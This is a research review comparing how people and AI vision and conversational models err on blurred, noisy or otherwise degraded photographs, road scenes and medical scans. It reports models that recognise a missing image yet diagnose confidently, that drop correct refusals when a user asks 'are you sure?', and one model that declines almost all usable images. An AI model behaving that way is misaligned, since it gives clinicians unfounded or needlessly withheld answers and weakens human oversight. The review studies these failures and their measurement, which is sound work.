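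Accuracies on undistorted photographs cluster near the top of the scale, so Xu and colleagues first converted each accuracy *a* to a logit, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)). They then measured the difficulty of each condition by Glass's delta:

Δ = (*l*_d − *l*_u) / *s*_u,

where *l*_d and *l*_u are the average logits for distorted and undistorted images, and *s*_u is the standard deviation for undistorted images. In their data, *l*_u was 2.14, an accuracy of about 89%, and *s*_u was 0.28. If people score 70% under some level of blur, their logit is 0.85 and Δ is about −4.6. A level of noise with the same Δ counts as equally difficult, however different it looks. The measure Δᵥ that Hu and colleagues used comes from the pixels alone, whereas this one needs human answers for every condition.

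A statistical clustering method then divided the conditions into four ranges:

- **Reference:** the images are about as easy as undistorted ones.
- **Near:** people lose a moderate amount of accuracy.
- **Far:** people lose much more, at a rate that varies with the distortion.
- **Extreme:** people do no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues left the extreme range out of their comparison of models, because errors there are only guesses. The far range is less well defined than the others, since few conditions fall in it.

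People's errors also change with difficulty. In the near range, participants tended to miss the same photographs and often gave the same wrong answer, as if the damage suggested a particular alternative. As the damage increased, their errors varied more from person to person. At very low contrast, however, they still missed largely the same photographs but gave different wrong answers.

Xu and colleagues compared which categories people confused with each other. The patterns of confusion were much more alike between conditions of similar difficulty than between conditions that shared only a distortion type. A single benchmark average for "blur" therefore combines conditions in which people make quite different mistakes.

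### Which models make human-like errors

Xu and colleagues compared people with 31 models from three families. The first two were convolutional networks, which process an image with small local filters, and vision transformers, which divide it into patches and relate every patch to the others. The third was vision-language models, which included several versions of CLIP and a related model called BLIP. These mostly work by matching images to text, and none of the 31 was a conversational model like those DriveBench tested. Xu and colleagues count EfficientNet as a transformer, but it is a convolutional network.

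For each condition, the researchers averaged a model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided this by the same average for pairs of people. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's errors resembled people's errors as closely as people's errors resembled each other's.

The vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. In the near range, they and the convolutional networks had higher ratios than the vision transformers. In the far range, they were level with the transformers, and both were ahead of the convolutional networks, whose error consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. (The paper's introduction reverses the order of the other two families, but its abstract and results agree on this one.)

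High accuracy did not make a model's errors more human-like. Vision transformers were typically more accurate than convolutional networks on undistorted images, but they made the least human-like errors on mildly difficult images.

No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. One participant's misclassification of a photograph predicted another participant's response better than any model's answer did. Even the most human-like models must therefore have relied partly on different features of the images than people did.

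Xu and colleagues suggest that language may make vision-language models' confusions more like people's. Another possible explanation is the training data, since CLIP learned from far more varied images than most of the other models. The design of the image encoder evidently matters too, because versions of CLIP with a convolutional encoder, like ordinary convolutional networks, were more human-like in the near range than in the far range. Training two models on the same images, one with captions and one without, would help separate these explanations.

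The ratios are also based on only four people per condition. Those four agree little with each other on harder images, which makes the denominator small and uncertain.

### From a human lead to a machine lead

For years, studies usually found that people recognise degraded images far better than machines do. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, cite several such studies published between 2018 and 2024. They argue that the usual tests have since become too easy because the web images used to train newer models already include plenty of blur, noise and compression.

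They therefore created six artificial distortions that are unlikely to appear in models' training data. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another redraws it in short vertical lines. A third shifts horizontal strips sideways, like a digital glitch. A fourth alternates bright and dark squares across the image. The last two cover it with geometric shapes or with patches cut from other photographs ("stickers").

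Nineteen people sorted the images into 16 categories. They had 2.5 seconds to view each image and another two seconds to answer. The study also tested 58 vision models and two conversational models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five levels of distortion. EVA-G is the image classifier that scored highest overall.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | EVA-G |
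|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 48.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitch | 71.0 | 78.7 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 70.8 |
| Bright and dark squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 97.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 53.4 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 67.5 |

Both conversational models beat the average person overall, and EVA-G beat the best person. The older belief that people do better than networks was correct for the networks of its time. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network of that period, scored only 19.9% on the same test.

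The machines' lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. On the mosaic and glitch images, the average person did better than GPT-4o and about as well as EVA-G. A test with more distortions like these two would have put people ahead of the conversational models. The averages also depend on the strongest level of each distortion, which the researchers set so that either people or one vision network would score no better than chance.

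The shapes and stickers hide between 62% and 93% of the object, so some of the models' success may come from other parts of the image. Li and colleagues suspect that models use what remains of the background. A patch of open water, for example, might be enough to suggest a boat. Background is legitimate evidence, but a car that relied on it could report a pedestrian just because the scene contains a crossing.

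The "best person" column also slightly overstates human performance. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the 55.2% must combine the results of at least three people.

The models' errors were only moderately human-like. Li and colleagues report an error consistency between models and people of 0 to 0.4 in their text, but 0.15 to 0.45 in a figure caption. They conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people.

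However, part of the gap follows from the difference in accuracy. EVA-G's accuracy was 20.5 points above the average person's, so one must be right and the other wrong on at least 20.5% of images. That limits their error consistency to about 0.60, even if the model fails only on images that people also get wrong. On the other hand, the study appears to have calculated error consistency over all the images together, and mixing mild and severe distortions would raise it.

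### Changes that look harmless to people

A change that people hardly notice can cause models to make errors that people would not. VLM-RobustBench, the general benchmark in which mild glass blur did more harm than strong darkening, includes several changes that may have this effect. Flipping an image top to bottom lowered the nine conversational models' accuracy by 10.3 points on average on the more visual set of questions. Enlarging the image threefold lowered it by about 16 points, and the strongest level of one type of noise by about 8.5. Most of the models lost less than one point under the strongest JPEG compression.

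Saxena and colleagues also checked whether stronger versions of the same corruption reduced accuracy more. They calculated the rank correlation between severity and lost accuracy, where 1 means that each increase in severity lowers accuracy further. It was 0.71 on the visual questions and only 0.34 on the questions that need expert knowledge. A stronger version reduced accuracy less than a weaker one in 30% of cases on the visual questions and 56% on the expert-knowledge questions.

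Glass blur was one of these cases. The mildest version lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by 7.0 points and the strongest by 4.1. The corruption scrambles neighbouring pixels and smooths the result, so the stronger smoothing may have hidden some of the scrambling.

Saxena and colleagues presented a later version of the study at a 2026 machine-learning conference. They extended the test to 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and again found that how bad an image looks to a person does not reliably predict a model's errors.

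No people took the test, though, so it does not show which of the models' errors people would not have made. The researchers set the severity levels by choosing values for each filter. Flipping an image can also change the correct answer, since it swaps left and right and makes text hard to read. In the data that Xu and colleagues analysed, rotating photographs by 180 degrees significantly lowered people's accuracy, but quarter turns did not.

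### Conversational models and people on the same scenes

A model can describe an image as well as a person while relying on different parts of it. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models released between 2017 and 2025 with people on 200 images, half of them film scenes with complex social situations. Twenty people described each image, and another group chose the best description as the standard. Descriptions from the recent conversational models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, were about as close to that standard as the next-best human descriptions.

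The researchers then covered a third of each image, in three different positions, and collected new descriptions from models and people. If hiding one region changed people's descriptions the most but hiding another changed the model's the most, the two had relied on different regions. The recent models still occasionally differed from people in this way, but they had almost stopped making errors such as missing or inventing objects. Each image was compared using only three positions, so some of the mismatches are probably due to chance.

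Researchers have compared people's and models' answers about road scenes without checking whether the answers are right. For *Robusto-1 Dataset*, Cusipuma, Ortega and colleagues (2025) asked nine people and six conversational models 15 questions about each of seven dashcam clips from Peru. In one scene, a police officer signals the driver to go through a red light. The researchers converted each answer into a vector and measured how similar the patterns of answers were.

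The models gave similar answers on every type of question. People agreed closely on multiple-choice questions, such as whether the situation was hazardous, but hardly at all on hypothetical ones, such as what would have had to happen for the car to crash. Cusipuma and colleagues suggest that the models answer alike because they have similar designs and learned from much the same internet data.

*Robusto-2* (Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same group, complicates the earlier result. In it, 20 licensed drivers, half from Lima and half from New York, and ten conversational models answered 20 questions about each of 20 clips. When rating things such as hazard and clutter from 1 to 10, drivers from the two cities gave similar ratings, and the models' ratings were further from the drivers'.

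For written answers, another language model scored how well each pair agreed, from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. Agreement between people and models averaged 0.218. This fell to −0.004 when the researchers left out models from the same family as the scoring model, which was therefore probably biased towards its own family. Among the ten models, the two Gemini models agreed with each other at 0.90, while the open models averaged 0.34 with one another. The Gemini models also received one frame of video per second, while the open models received ten.

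The choice of clips also affects these figures. Cespedes and colleagues started with 200 clips and chose from those on which models disagreed most, which makes models look less alike than they would on ordinary footage. Traffic made the scenes difficult, and the researchers added no fog, blur or other corruption.

Neither Robusto study scored the answers for correctness, so neither can show whether errors are human-like. When two viewers agree, they could both be right or both have made the same mistake. Cespedes and colleagues propose scoring the questions that have a definite answer, such as how many pedestrians are in view.

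DriveBench includes correct answers, but it has only about 15 human answers per condition, so an estimate of error consistency would be uncertain by roughly 0.4 in either direction.

### Errors in radiology reports

The largest gap in the medical evidence is the lack of error consistency figures for clinicians and models on degraded scans. The best available data on whether their errors overlap come from ordinary chest radiographs. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023) compares radiologists' original reports with a vision-language model's reports for the same patients. Among cases with an error in at least one of the two reports, 73% in one dataset and 79% in another had an error in only one. In 17% and 40% of those cases, respectively, the radiologist's report contained a clinically significant error and the model's did not.

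These percentages are compatible with some images being difficult for both radiologists and the model. If both make errors equally often, 73% non-overlap means that each shares about 43% of its errors with the other. Chance alone would make that share equal to the error rate. If each made errors in 20% of reports, for example, 43% would be more than twice the chance level.

Radiologists also disagree about what counts as an error. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed reports written by a model. Of the 369 sentences that received a correction, 295 were flagged by only one radiologist. For one report, one reviewer found a critical error, another found a minor omission and the third changed nothing. Such disagreement makes model and human errors seem to overlap less than they do, because a reviewer may flag a mistake in one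 report and miss the same mistake in the other.

General models may also fail on scans that experts find manageable. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiology experts substantially outperformed general multimodal models, which most often erred by missing findings that were visible in the image. Those models are now a year or more old, so the gap may have narrowed. Still, GPT-4o was already beating the average person on distorted everyday objects in 2025, so doing well on that kind of test did not guarantee doing well on scans.

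### From everyday objects to expert tasks

The results on everyday objects only partly carry over to scans and road scenes. It still seems true that equal accuracy can hide different errors, since radiologists and specialist networks diverged on soft tissue lesions when Makino and colleagues blurred mammograms. The ranking of model families is much less likely to hold, because the web probably has far fewer radiographs than photos of dogs and boats.

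Agreement between people is also a weaker benchmark for models in medicine than in everyday object recognition. Almost everyone is an expert at recognising a dog, so two randomly chosen people make a fair standard, but radiologists differ in training and in how readily they report disease. If two radiologists agree only weakly, a model could match that level of agreement and still make many errors that neither of them would make.

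A human difficulty scale for scans would need separate versions for different findings, since blur that hides microcalcifications from radiologists can leave soft tissue lesions visible. It would also take many expert readings to build, because experts would have to read scans at each level of each corruption.

Misclassification agreement doesn't work for yes-or-no questions. If a radiologist and a network are both wrong about whether a breast contains cancer, they must have given the same answer. The measure is useful when there are at least three possible answers, such as when a viewer has to name a skin disease or say what another car is doing.

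Error consistency works for yes-or-no questions, but when disease is rare, it can barely reflect the errors that matter most. Suppose a radiologist and a network each read the same 1,000 mammograms, ten of which show cancer. Each misses three cancers and raises 50 false alarms, and their false alarms are unrelated. If they miss the same three cancers, their error consistency is 0.05. If they have no missed cancers in common, it is −0.01. The measure barely changes because false alarms make up nearly all the errors. Calculating it for the cancers alone would reveal the difference, but ten cancers are too few for a stable estimate. A study would need many more cancers than an ordinary screening sample of this size contains.

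## Recognising that an image is too poor

A shared error does less harm if one of the viewers notices that the image is inadequate. Suppose movement has blurred a mammogram so badly that small calcium deposits would not show. A model that notices the problem could do any of the following:

- name the corruption ("this image has motion blur");
- judge that the image can't support an answer ("calcifications would not be visible here");
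- lower its confidence, say from 95% to 60%;
- decline to answer and ask for a new image.

A model may recognise that a mammogram is blurred and still report a normal breast with 95% confidence, in which case recognising the blur does not help the patient. Whether an image is too poor also depends on the question, since a blurred mammogram may still be good enough to show a large mass.

### Naming a distortion

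*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) applied 27 distortions at five strengths to 100 ordinary photographs, producing 13,500 images. For each image, 18 conversational models chose one of four answers, each naming a distortion type and strength, such as "Gaussian blur, level 3". Three people with at least a year's experience in imaging answered the same questions about 256 of the images. The study did not test specialist networks.

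The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, was right 61.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 51.6% of the time, while guessing would score 25%. The three people averaged 60.2%. Their majority answer scored 65.7%, but that figure leaves out 23 images on which all three disagreed. If those count as failures, it falls to 59.8%, so the best model did about as well as the three people.

People and models both judged the type of damage more accurately than its strength. People chose the right type 83.6% of the time and the right strength 69.9% of the time. When models got the strength wrong, they underestimated it more often than they overestimated it. GPT-5.4 was right on 38.4% of images at the mildest level and 72.9% at the strongest.

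The widest gap reported between people and models was on denoising artefacts, the over-smooth look that software leaves when it removes noise. People identified these 83.3% of the time, while the models averaged 26.2%, barely above chance. Goyal and colleagues suggest that models confuse the smoothing with mild blur. The human figure comes from only six answers, five of them correct, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 44% to 97%. Even the low end is well above the models' average, but the gap is likely to be somewhat exaggerated because it was selected as the widest across 27 distortions.

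The answer options may have helped everyone. One wrong option has the right type but the wrong strength, and another has the right strength but the wrong type. The correct answer is therefore usually the only one that shares its type with one option and its strength with another, so a careful test-taker could often find it without looking at the image. The models scored too low to have used this pattern fully, but a text-only control would show whether they used it at all.

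Every question also states that the image is distorted. The test therefore measures whether a model can name a distortion it has been told about, which is easier than noticing one while answering a question about something else.

### Rating the quality of a scan

In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) asked 16 open conversational models to rate the quality of medical images from 1 to 5. They used the corrupted scans, photographs and microscope images that Imam and colleagues had made. No clinicians rated the images, so the study shows how the models' ratings changed but not what they should have been.

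Pixelation lowered the average rating by 20.6%, from about 3.3 to 2.6, while changes in brightness lowered it by less than 1%. Some ratings rose even though the images had been degraded. One model's ratings rose by 31.4% when the researchers added impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, to mammograms with calcifications. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that the model mistook the noise for medical detail. White specks look rather like calcifications, so the corruption most likely to cause a false alarm may also be one that a model fails to report.

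The researchers then showed the models clean images with an added sentence about each image's source. Saying that an image came from a world-class institution raised the average rating by 17.2%. Saying that it came from an old device lowered the average by 14.7%, nearly three-quarters as much as pixelating the image did. For the two MedGemma models, mentioning an old device lowered ratings by nearly 38%. Old devices are more likely to produce poor images, so the sentence is reasonable evidence when an image is hard to judge, but the models could see the images themselves.

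InternVL-8B's ratings of mammograms with calcifications rose by an average of 95.6% across all the added sentences, both flattering and unflattering. The model may have been reacting more to the presence of extra text than to its meaning. Hospital images often arrive with notes about the scanner and the clinic, so a quality check that works well when given only the image may fail once it is connected to hospital records.

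*DrVD-Bench* (2025) also tested whether models could recognise problems with medical images. GPT-4o scored 66 and the reasoning model o1 scored 50, while random answers would score 49. Both models are old, but the results show that a model designed to reason at length isn't necessarily better at spotting a bad image. In *DistortBench*, turning on extended reasoning lowered accuracy in four of five comparisons.

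### Accuracy and confidence in MedQ-Deg

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of confidence on degraded medical images. It has 24,894 multiple-choice questions covering 18 kinds of degradation and seven kinds of image, including CT, MRI, ultrasound and tissue slides. The researchers tested 40 conversational models: nine commercial, 21 open general-purpose and ten medical.

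Three radiologists set the severity levels by viewing each degradation at increasing strength. L0 is the clean image. At L1 the features needed for diagnosis are still intact, and at L2 diagnosis is difficult but feasible. The radiologists also reviewed the degraded questions and removed about 8.3% of them because the degradation had destroyed the evidence or the text gave away the answer.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent, calculated from the results for each model.

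| Models | Clean (L0) | Mild (L1) | Severe (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial (9) | 65.9 | 65.0 | 60.2 |
| Open general (21) | 58.6 | 57.3 | 52.8 |
| Medical (10) | 63.7 | 62.5 | 57.9 |
| All 40 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 55.7 |

Liu and colleagues describe the result as a collapse in accuracy, which is too strong for an average loss of six points. They also describe a cliff between L1 and L2. Accuracy did fall about four times as much there as between L0 and L1, but the radiologists had set L1 at a point where the evidence was still intact, so the uneven drops may simply reflect where they set the levels.

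Medical artefacts, such as the streaks in a CT scan made from too few angles, lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on average, and changes in brightness or contrast lowered it by 2.0. The benchmark also includes MedGemma and Gemma 3, the medical and general models that Zhong and colleagues had compared on clean images. At L2, the two sizes of MedGemma lost 4.7 and 5.7 points, while the same sizes of Gemma 3 lost 6.9 and 8.6. Medical training may therefore have reduced the loss, although the larger MedGemma was less accurate than the larger Gemma 3 on severely degraded images (49.2% against 52.5%).

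To measure confidence, the researchers asked each question ten times, with a setting that lets the model's answers vary. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the ten answers that went to option *i*, and there are *K* options, confidence is

*C* = 1 − *H* / ln *K*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

*H* is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they are spread. *C* is 1 if all ten answers are the same and 0 if they are spread evenly over the options. Calibration shift is average confidence minus accuracy:

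Δ = average *C* − accuracy.

A positive shift is meant to indicate overconfidence. Liu and colleagues report that the shift was positive for all 40 models at every level and grew from L0 to L2. They call this the "AI Dunning-Kruger effect", after the idea that people with little skill overestimate their ability.

### Is repeated agreement a fair measure of confidence?

Agreement between repeated answers measures how stable an answer is, not how likely the viewer thinks it is to be right. Suppose a radiologist knows that the most likely diagnosis in a certain kind of case is right 80% of the time. Asked ten times about each such case, she sensibly gives that diagnosis every time. Her *C* is 1 and her accuracy is 80%, so the formula scores her as overconfident by 20 points, even if she says "I'm 80% sure" each time.

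Suppose a model has the same knowledge as the radiologist but gives the most likely diagnosis in eight answers out of ten and the only plausible alternative in the other two. With four options, its *C* is 0.64. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, so its shift is −4 points. The model looks much better calibrated than the radiologist, although it is less accurate and no better at detecting its own limits.

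Entropy also gives some odd rankings. A model that splits its ten answers equally between two of four options has a *C* of 0.50. One that chooses a single option seven times and each of the others once has a *C* of only 0.32, although it favours one answer more clearly. The size of a calibration shift therefore can't be read as percentage points of overconfidence.

The growth in the shift is better evidence than its size, because the method is the same at each level. But if confidence did not change from L0 to L2, the shift would grow by the full average loss of accuracy, 5.8 points. A model also counts as showing the effect if its confidence falls by five points and its accuracy by six. The result means that the models' accuracy fell faster than the consistency of their answers. That is still a problem for anyone who hopes to use disagreement between repeated answers as a warning.

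The claim that weaker models are more overconfident follows partly from the formula, which subtracts accuracy from confidence. If two models have similar confidence, the less accurate one gets a higher shift, whether or not it is worse at recognising its limits.

In *MedQ-Deg*, clinicians set the severity levels and screened the images but didn't answer the questions, so the results don't show whether doctors would have kept their accuracy or become less confident. The paper gives no figures for how far the clinicians agreed. Because the radiologists kept every image usable, the right response at L2 was still to answer. The benchmark therefore tests whether models become less sure as the images get worse, but not whether they can recognise when an image is too poor to use.

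### Declining to answer

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, gave models an "I don't know" option and degraded the images until they were completely black. They used retinal photographs, skin images and yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Only MedGemma answered enough clean cases correctly and with high confidence to be worth following as the images degraded. The study did not test clinicians or specialist networks.

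The researchers took cases that MedGemma had answered correctly and added noise or blur in 13 steps, followed by a black image. They defined the breaking point as the first step at which the share of confident, correct answers fell to the score MedGemma would get by always giving the same answer. The table shows how often MedGemma declined to answer. The clean column covers each full dataset, and the other columns cover the cases they degraded.

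| Images | Clean | Breaking point, noise | Breaking point, blur | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 2.9% | 35.2% | 84.0% | 100% |
| Skin images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Radiology questions | 0.1% | 15.6% | 13.3% | 11.7% |

On retinal photographs, how often the model declined to answer depended on where "I don't know" stood in the list of options. When it came last, the model declined more often as the evidence disappeared, but when the researchers moved it to the start or the middle, the model never declined on a black image. On skin images, it answered "A" for all 346 black squares.

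Some answers given at the breaking point were correct. On the radiology questions, the model answered 84.4% of the cases under noise, and about 80% of those answers were correct, though many had low confidence. Hao and Floresca count every answer at that point, right or wrong, as a "mirage", so their mirage rates of 16% to 100% are not error rates.

The study measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to each option, which avoids having to collect repeated answers. The model was typically less certain when it was wrong, but past the breaking point, 78.5% of its wrong answers about blurred skin images still met the study's standard for a confident answer. The driving models' calibration also worsened in glare.

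A high rate of declining doesn't show that a model recognises poor images either. Another model in the study, Ovis, declined to answer for every clean retinal photograph and for 98.6% of the radiology questions. Declining this often would keep it from misreading poor images, but would also make it useless on good ones. A fair test has to report how often a model declines on adequate images as well as on inadequate ones.

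The wording of a request can greatly change how often a model declines to diagnose from an inadequate image. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested MedGemma-4B on 200 images with the main lesion covered. The model declined to diagnose 12% of them when asked for a direct answer, but 72% when asked to describe the image first. This may be because the description records that no lesion is visible, and the model then uses that text in its answer. The instruction would be useful in a clinic if it left answers about visible lesions largely unchanged.

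### Clinicians' judgements and specialists' scores

Clinicians take the question into account when they judge an image. The radiologists who looked at increasingly degraded mammograms accepted more blur for soft tissue cases than for calcifications, which fits how blur affects their accuracy. But agreement between readers about simulated blur in mammograms averaged only 0.26, compared with 0.46 for the three people in *DistortBench*, though the tasks were different.

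Clinicians can also fail to recognise that they will misread an image. The dermatologists who reviewed images that networks had got wrong rated few of them as poor quality but misdiagnosed most of the others. Human graders sometimes misjudge whether an image is usable, as the disputed photographs in the Thai eye-screening programme showed.

Panel members agree so little that their opinion is a weak standard for judging whether a model should have declined. A better standard would be whether good readers get the diagnosis wrong on that image, or contradict their own reading of a clean version. None of these studies had clinicians and models judge whether the same degraded images were adequate, then checked their judgments against such a standard.

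Specialist networks' scores often fall when images degrade, but a lower score isn't necessarily a sign of doubt. Suppose a mammogram network gives a cancer a score of 0.8 on a sharp image and 0.1 on a blurred one. Its confidence in its own answer has risen, from 80% for "cancer" to 90% for "no cancer". In Makino and colleagues' study, blur also made the networks less likely to answer "malignant".

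Similarly, when a road detector discards a faint pedestrian at night, the car receives no signal that anything was uncertain. The detector produces the same output for an empty road as for a road the camera can't see.

Scores can also stay high on images that contain no evidence. The specialist network for chest radiographs still gave high scores on pure noise, while one multimodal model often declined to interpret it. Developers can add a separate network that checks image quality first, as some eye-screening systems do, but it may reject photographs that human experts can grade.

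### Why naming a problem does not solve it

Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence, in *Conviction Without Evidence*, that a model can notice a problem with an image and answer anyway. They gave a leading conversational model 60 questions from the Italian medical licensing exam, with each medical image replaced by a white rectangle. The instructions allowed the model to decline if the image was missing or unreadable. It initially pointed out the problem on 35 questions but still answered 29 of them confidently.

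Many of those answers were probably right. On 38 of the 60 questions, the model had earlier given the same correct answer ten times out of ten both with and without the image, because the written case was enough. Repeated agreement therefore doesn't show that the model used the image, and the researchers had also set it to vary its answers as little as possible. Answering from the text is sensible in an exam, but a doctor who orders a scan wants to learn something that isn't already in the notes.

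The model gave up all of its few initial refusals and produced a diagnosis when the researchers asked whether it was sure or claimed that three specialists disagreed. A doctor who asks "are you sure?" out of caution could therefore lead the model to replace a correct refusal with an unfounded diagnosis.

A model can name fog from the general look of the picture alone, but to take the fog into account when answering a question, it also has to work out whether the fog hides the particular thing the question is about. This is how one model in DriveBench could usually name the weather when asked and still answer "going ahead" every time.

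Scoring rules also discourage models from declining. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and declining earns nothing. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, so it pays only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

A model can only gain by guessing if a test does not penalise wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, the model should decline to answer unless it is at least 90% sure. *MedQ-Deg* does not penalise wrong answers, tells models to reply with a single letter and marks a reply without one as incorrect. Cheng and colleagues, whose models seldom flagged unreadable scans, also counted refusals as wrong. Developers who use such scores to choose between models will tend to favour those that guess.

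The software that a hospital or carmaker connects to the model can also discard a warning. A person would see the warning in a reply such as "the image appears blank, but the most likely answer is C", but software that extracts only the letter passes on a diagnosis that looks the same as one based on a clear scan.

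## What a person checking the same image can catch

A radiologist who checks a model's reading of a blurred scan is usually looking at the same blurred scan. To catch an error, the radiologist has to read the scan correctly, notice that the model has read it differently, and then act on their own reading. The error gets through if any of these steps fails, so

share of model errors caught = *r* × *n* × *w*.

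*r* is the chance that the person is right about an image the model got wrong, *n* is the chance that the person then notices the disagreement, and *w* is the chance that the person's reading is accepted over the model's.

### Errors that both viewers make

The value of *r* depends on how far the two viewers' errors overlap. If the model is wrong on a share *e*_M of images and the person on a share *e*_P, they are both wrong on a share

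*J* = *e*_M *e*_P + EC × (*e*_M + *e*_P − 2 *e*_M *e*_P) / 2,

where EC is error consistency, the measure of overlap beyond chance. The person can catch at most 1 − *J* / *e*_M of the model's errors.

| Error rate of each viewer | Error consistency | Both wrong, per 100 images | Most the person could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 12 | 40% |
| 40% | 0 | 16 | 60% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 28 | 30% |

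An overlap of 0.5 halves what the person could catch in both cases. Worse images add to the problem because they also raise the person's error rate. That figure is slightly above the range found for models and people in tests on distorted everyday objects, and nobody has measured the overlap for clinicians or drivers on degraded images.

These are upper limits because they assume the person always notices the disagreement and always prevails. If *n* is 80% and *w* is 70%, the person catches 45% of the errors in the first row and 22% in the second.

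Always going with the person's answer is not ideal either. In the second row, only the person is right on eight images, and only the model is right on another eight. On yes-or-no questions, the pair would therefore be 80% accurate, the same as the person or the model alone. The pair does better only if the person defers to the model more often when wrong than when right.

When there are more than two possible answers, a person and a model can both be wrong and still disagree. A driver who sees a bus where the model detects a truck may not know the right answer, but the disagreement is a reason to slow down.

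Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much two viewers of the same noisy image gain by combining their answers. They collected answers from people and from several convolutional image classifiers on 4,800 images of everyday objects with varying amounts of noise. On some images, at least five of the six people who saw them were wrong, but at most one of the five networks was. On others, all six people were right and confident, while at least four networks were wrong.

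The researchers assumed that each viewer has a hidden score for every possible label, and estimated the correlation *ρ* between two viewers' scores. It was around 0.4 for a person and a network, around 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. If *a* is how far the correct label stands out for one viewer and *σ* is the random variation in that viewer's scores, two equally good viewers together have a signal of

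(*a* / *σ*) × √(2 / (1 + *ρ*)).

The pair's signal is 20% stronger than one viewer's with a correlation of 0.4, but only 8% stronger with 0.7. Combining a person with a network therefore worked well, especially on very noisy images, but only if the network was good enough. Adding AlexNet, the weakest network, sometimes helped a person less than adding a second person did.

In this study, a statistical formula combined the answers, and nobody saw anyone else's. The results show how much a person and a network could correct each other's errors. In practice, a person who sees the network's answer is likely to correct less.

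### Errors that are easy to see but hard to expect

*r* stays high for non-human errors, which people viewing the image would not make, because anyone who studies the image will probably see that the model is wrong. But it is hard to know which images to study, since they don't look suspicious.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 look degraded. It makes 30 errors on the degraded scans and 70 on the others. A radiologist reads 60% of those 30 scans and 95% of those 70 correctly. The radiologist could catch about 85 of the 100 errors by checking every scan carefully. Checking only the scans that look degraded would save 90% of the work but catch only 18 errors.

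The 70 errors on good-looking scans are plausible. The prostate cancer network missed tumours on slides that were only slightly blurred, and in VLM-RobustBench, mildly scrambling the pixels did more harm than strongly darkening the image. With human-like errors, by contrast, the image is visibly bad, so the checker expects trouble but may not be able to do better than the model.

### Clinicians who see wrong advice

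Several experiments have deliberately given clinicians wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, calls a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest example. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

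In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without commercial software that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. The two readings were at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software had marked a harmless feature such as a vessel loop.

The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists in Dratsch et al. rated correctly, and the share of falsely marked vessels that the radiologists in Kim et al. rated as certainly normal.

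| Experience | Mammograms, right advice | Mammograms, wrong advice | Vessels, no software | Vessels, false mark shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience protected readers from wrong advice completely in one study and partly in the other. The mammogram figures exaggerate the harm of wrong advice because the baseline is right advice rather than no advice. The comparison in the vessel study is fairer, but that study had only three radiologists at each experience level.

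The software also helped the least experienced readers, who found all the aneurysms with it instead of 69% of them. Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms, so the study can't show what happens when software misses something. Many readers trusted that the product had been tuned for sensitivity and worried little about misses. That trust would be risky on poor images if the software fails mostly by missing things, as the road detector did with people at night.

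In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed five public experiments to compare people's answers before and after they saw wrong advice. None of the experiments was about degraded images. In one, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged cases where the AI was wrong. They were right on 51.0% of these cases before seeing its advice and 43.9% after. In a similar experiment on judging art, the accuracy of 244 people without special training fell from 51.2% to 34.0%.

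On about half of the images that the AI got wrong, participants were therefore also wrong before they saw any advice. In the dermatology group, these initial mistakes lowered accuracy far more than the advice did, which reduced it by seven points. Members of this group kept 85% of their correct answers when the AI disagreed, but corrected only 10% of their own mistakes when the AI was right. They may have resisted bad advice mostly because they resisted advice in general.

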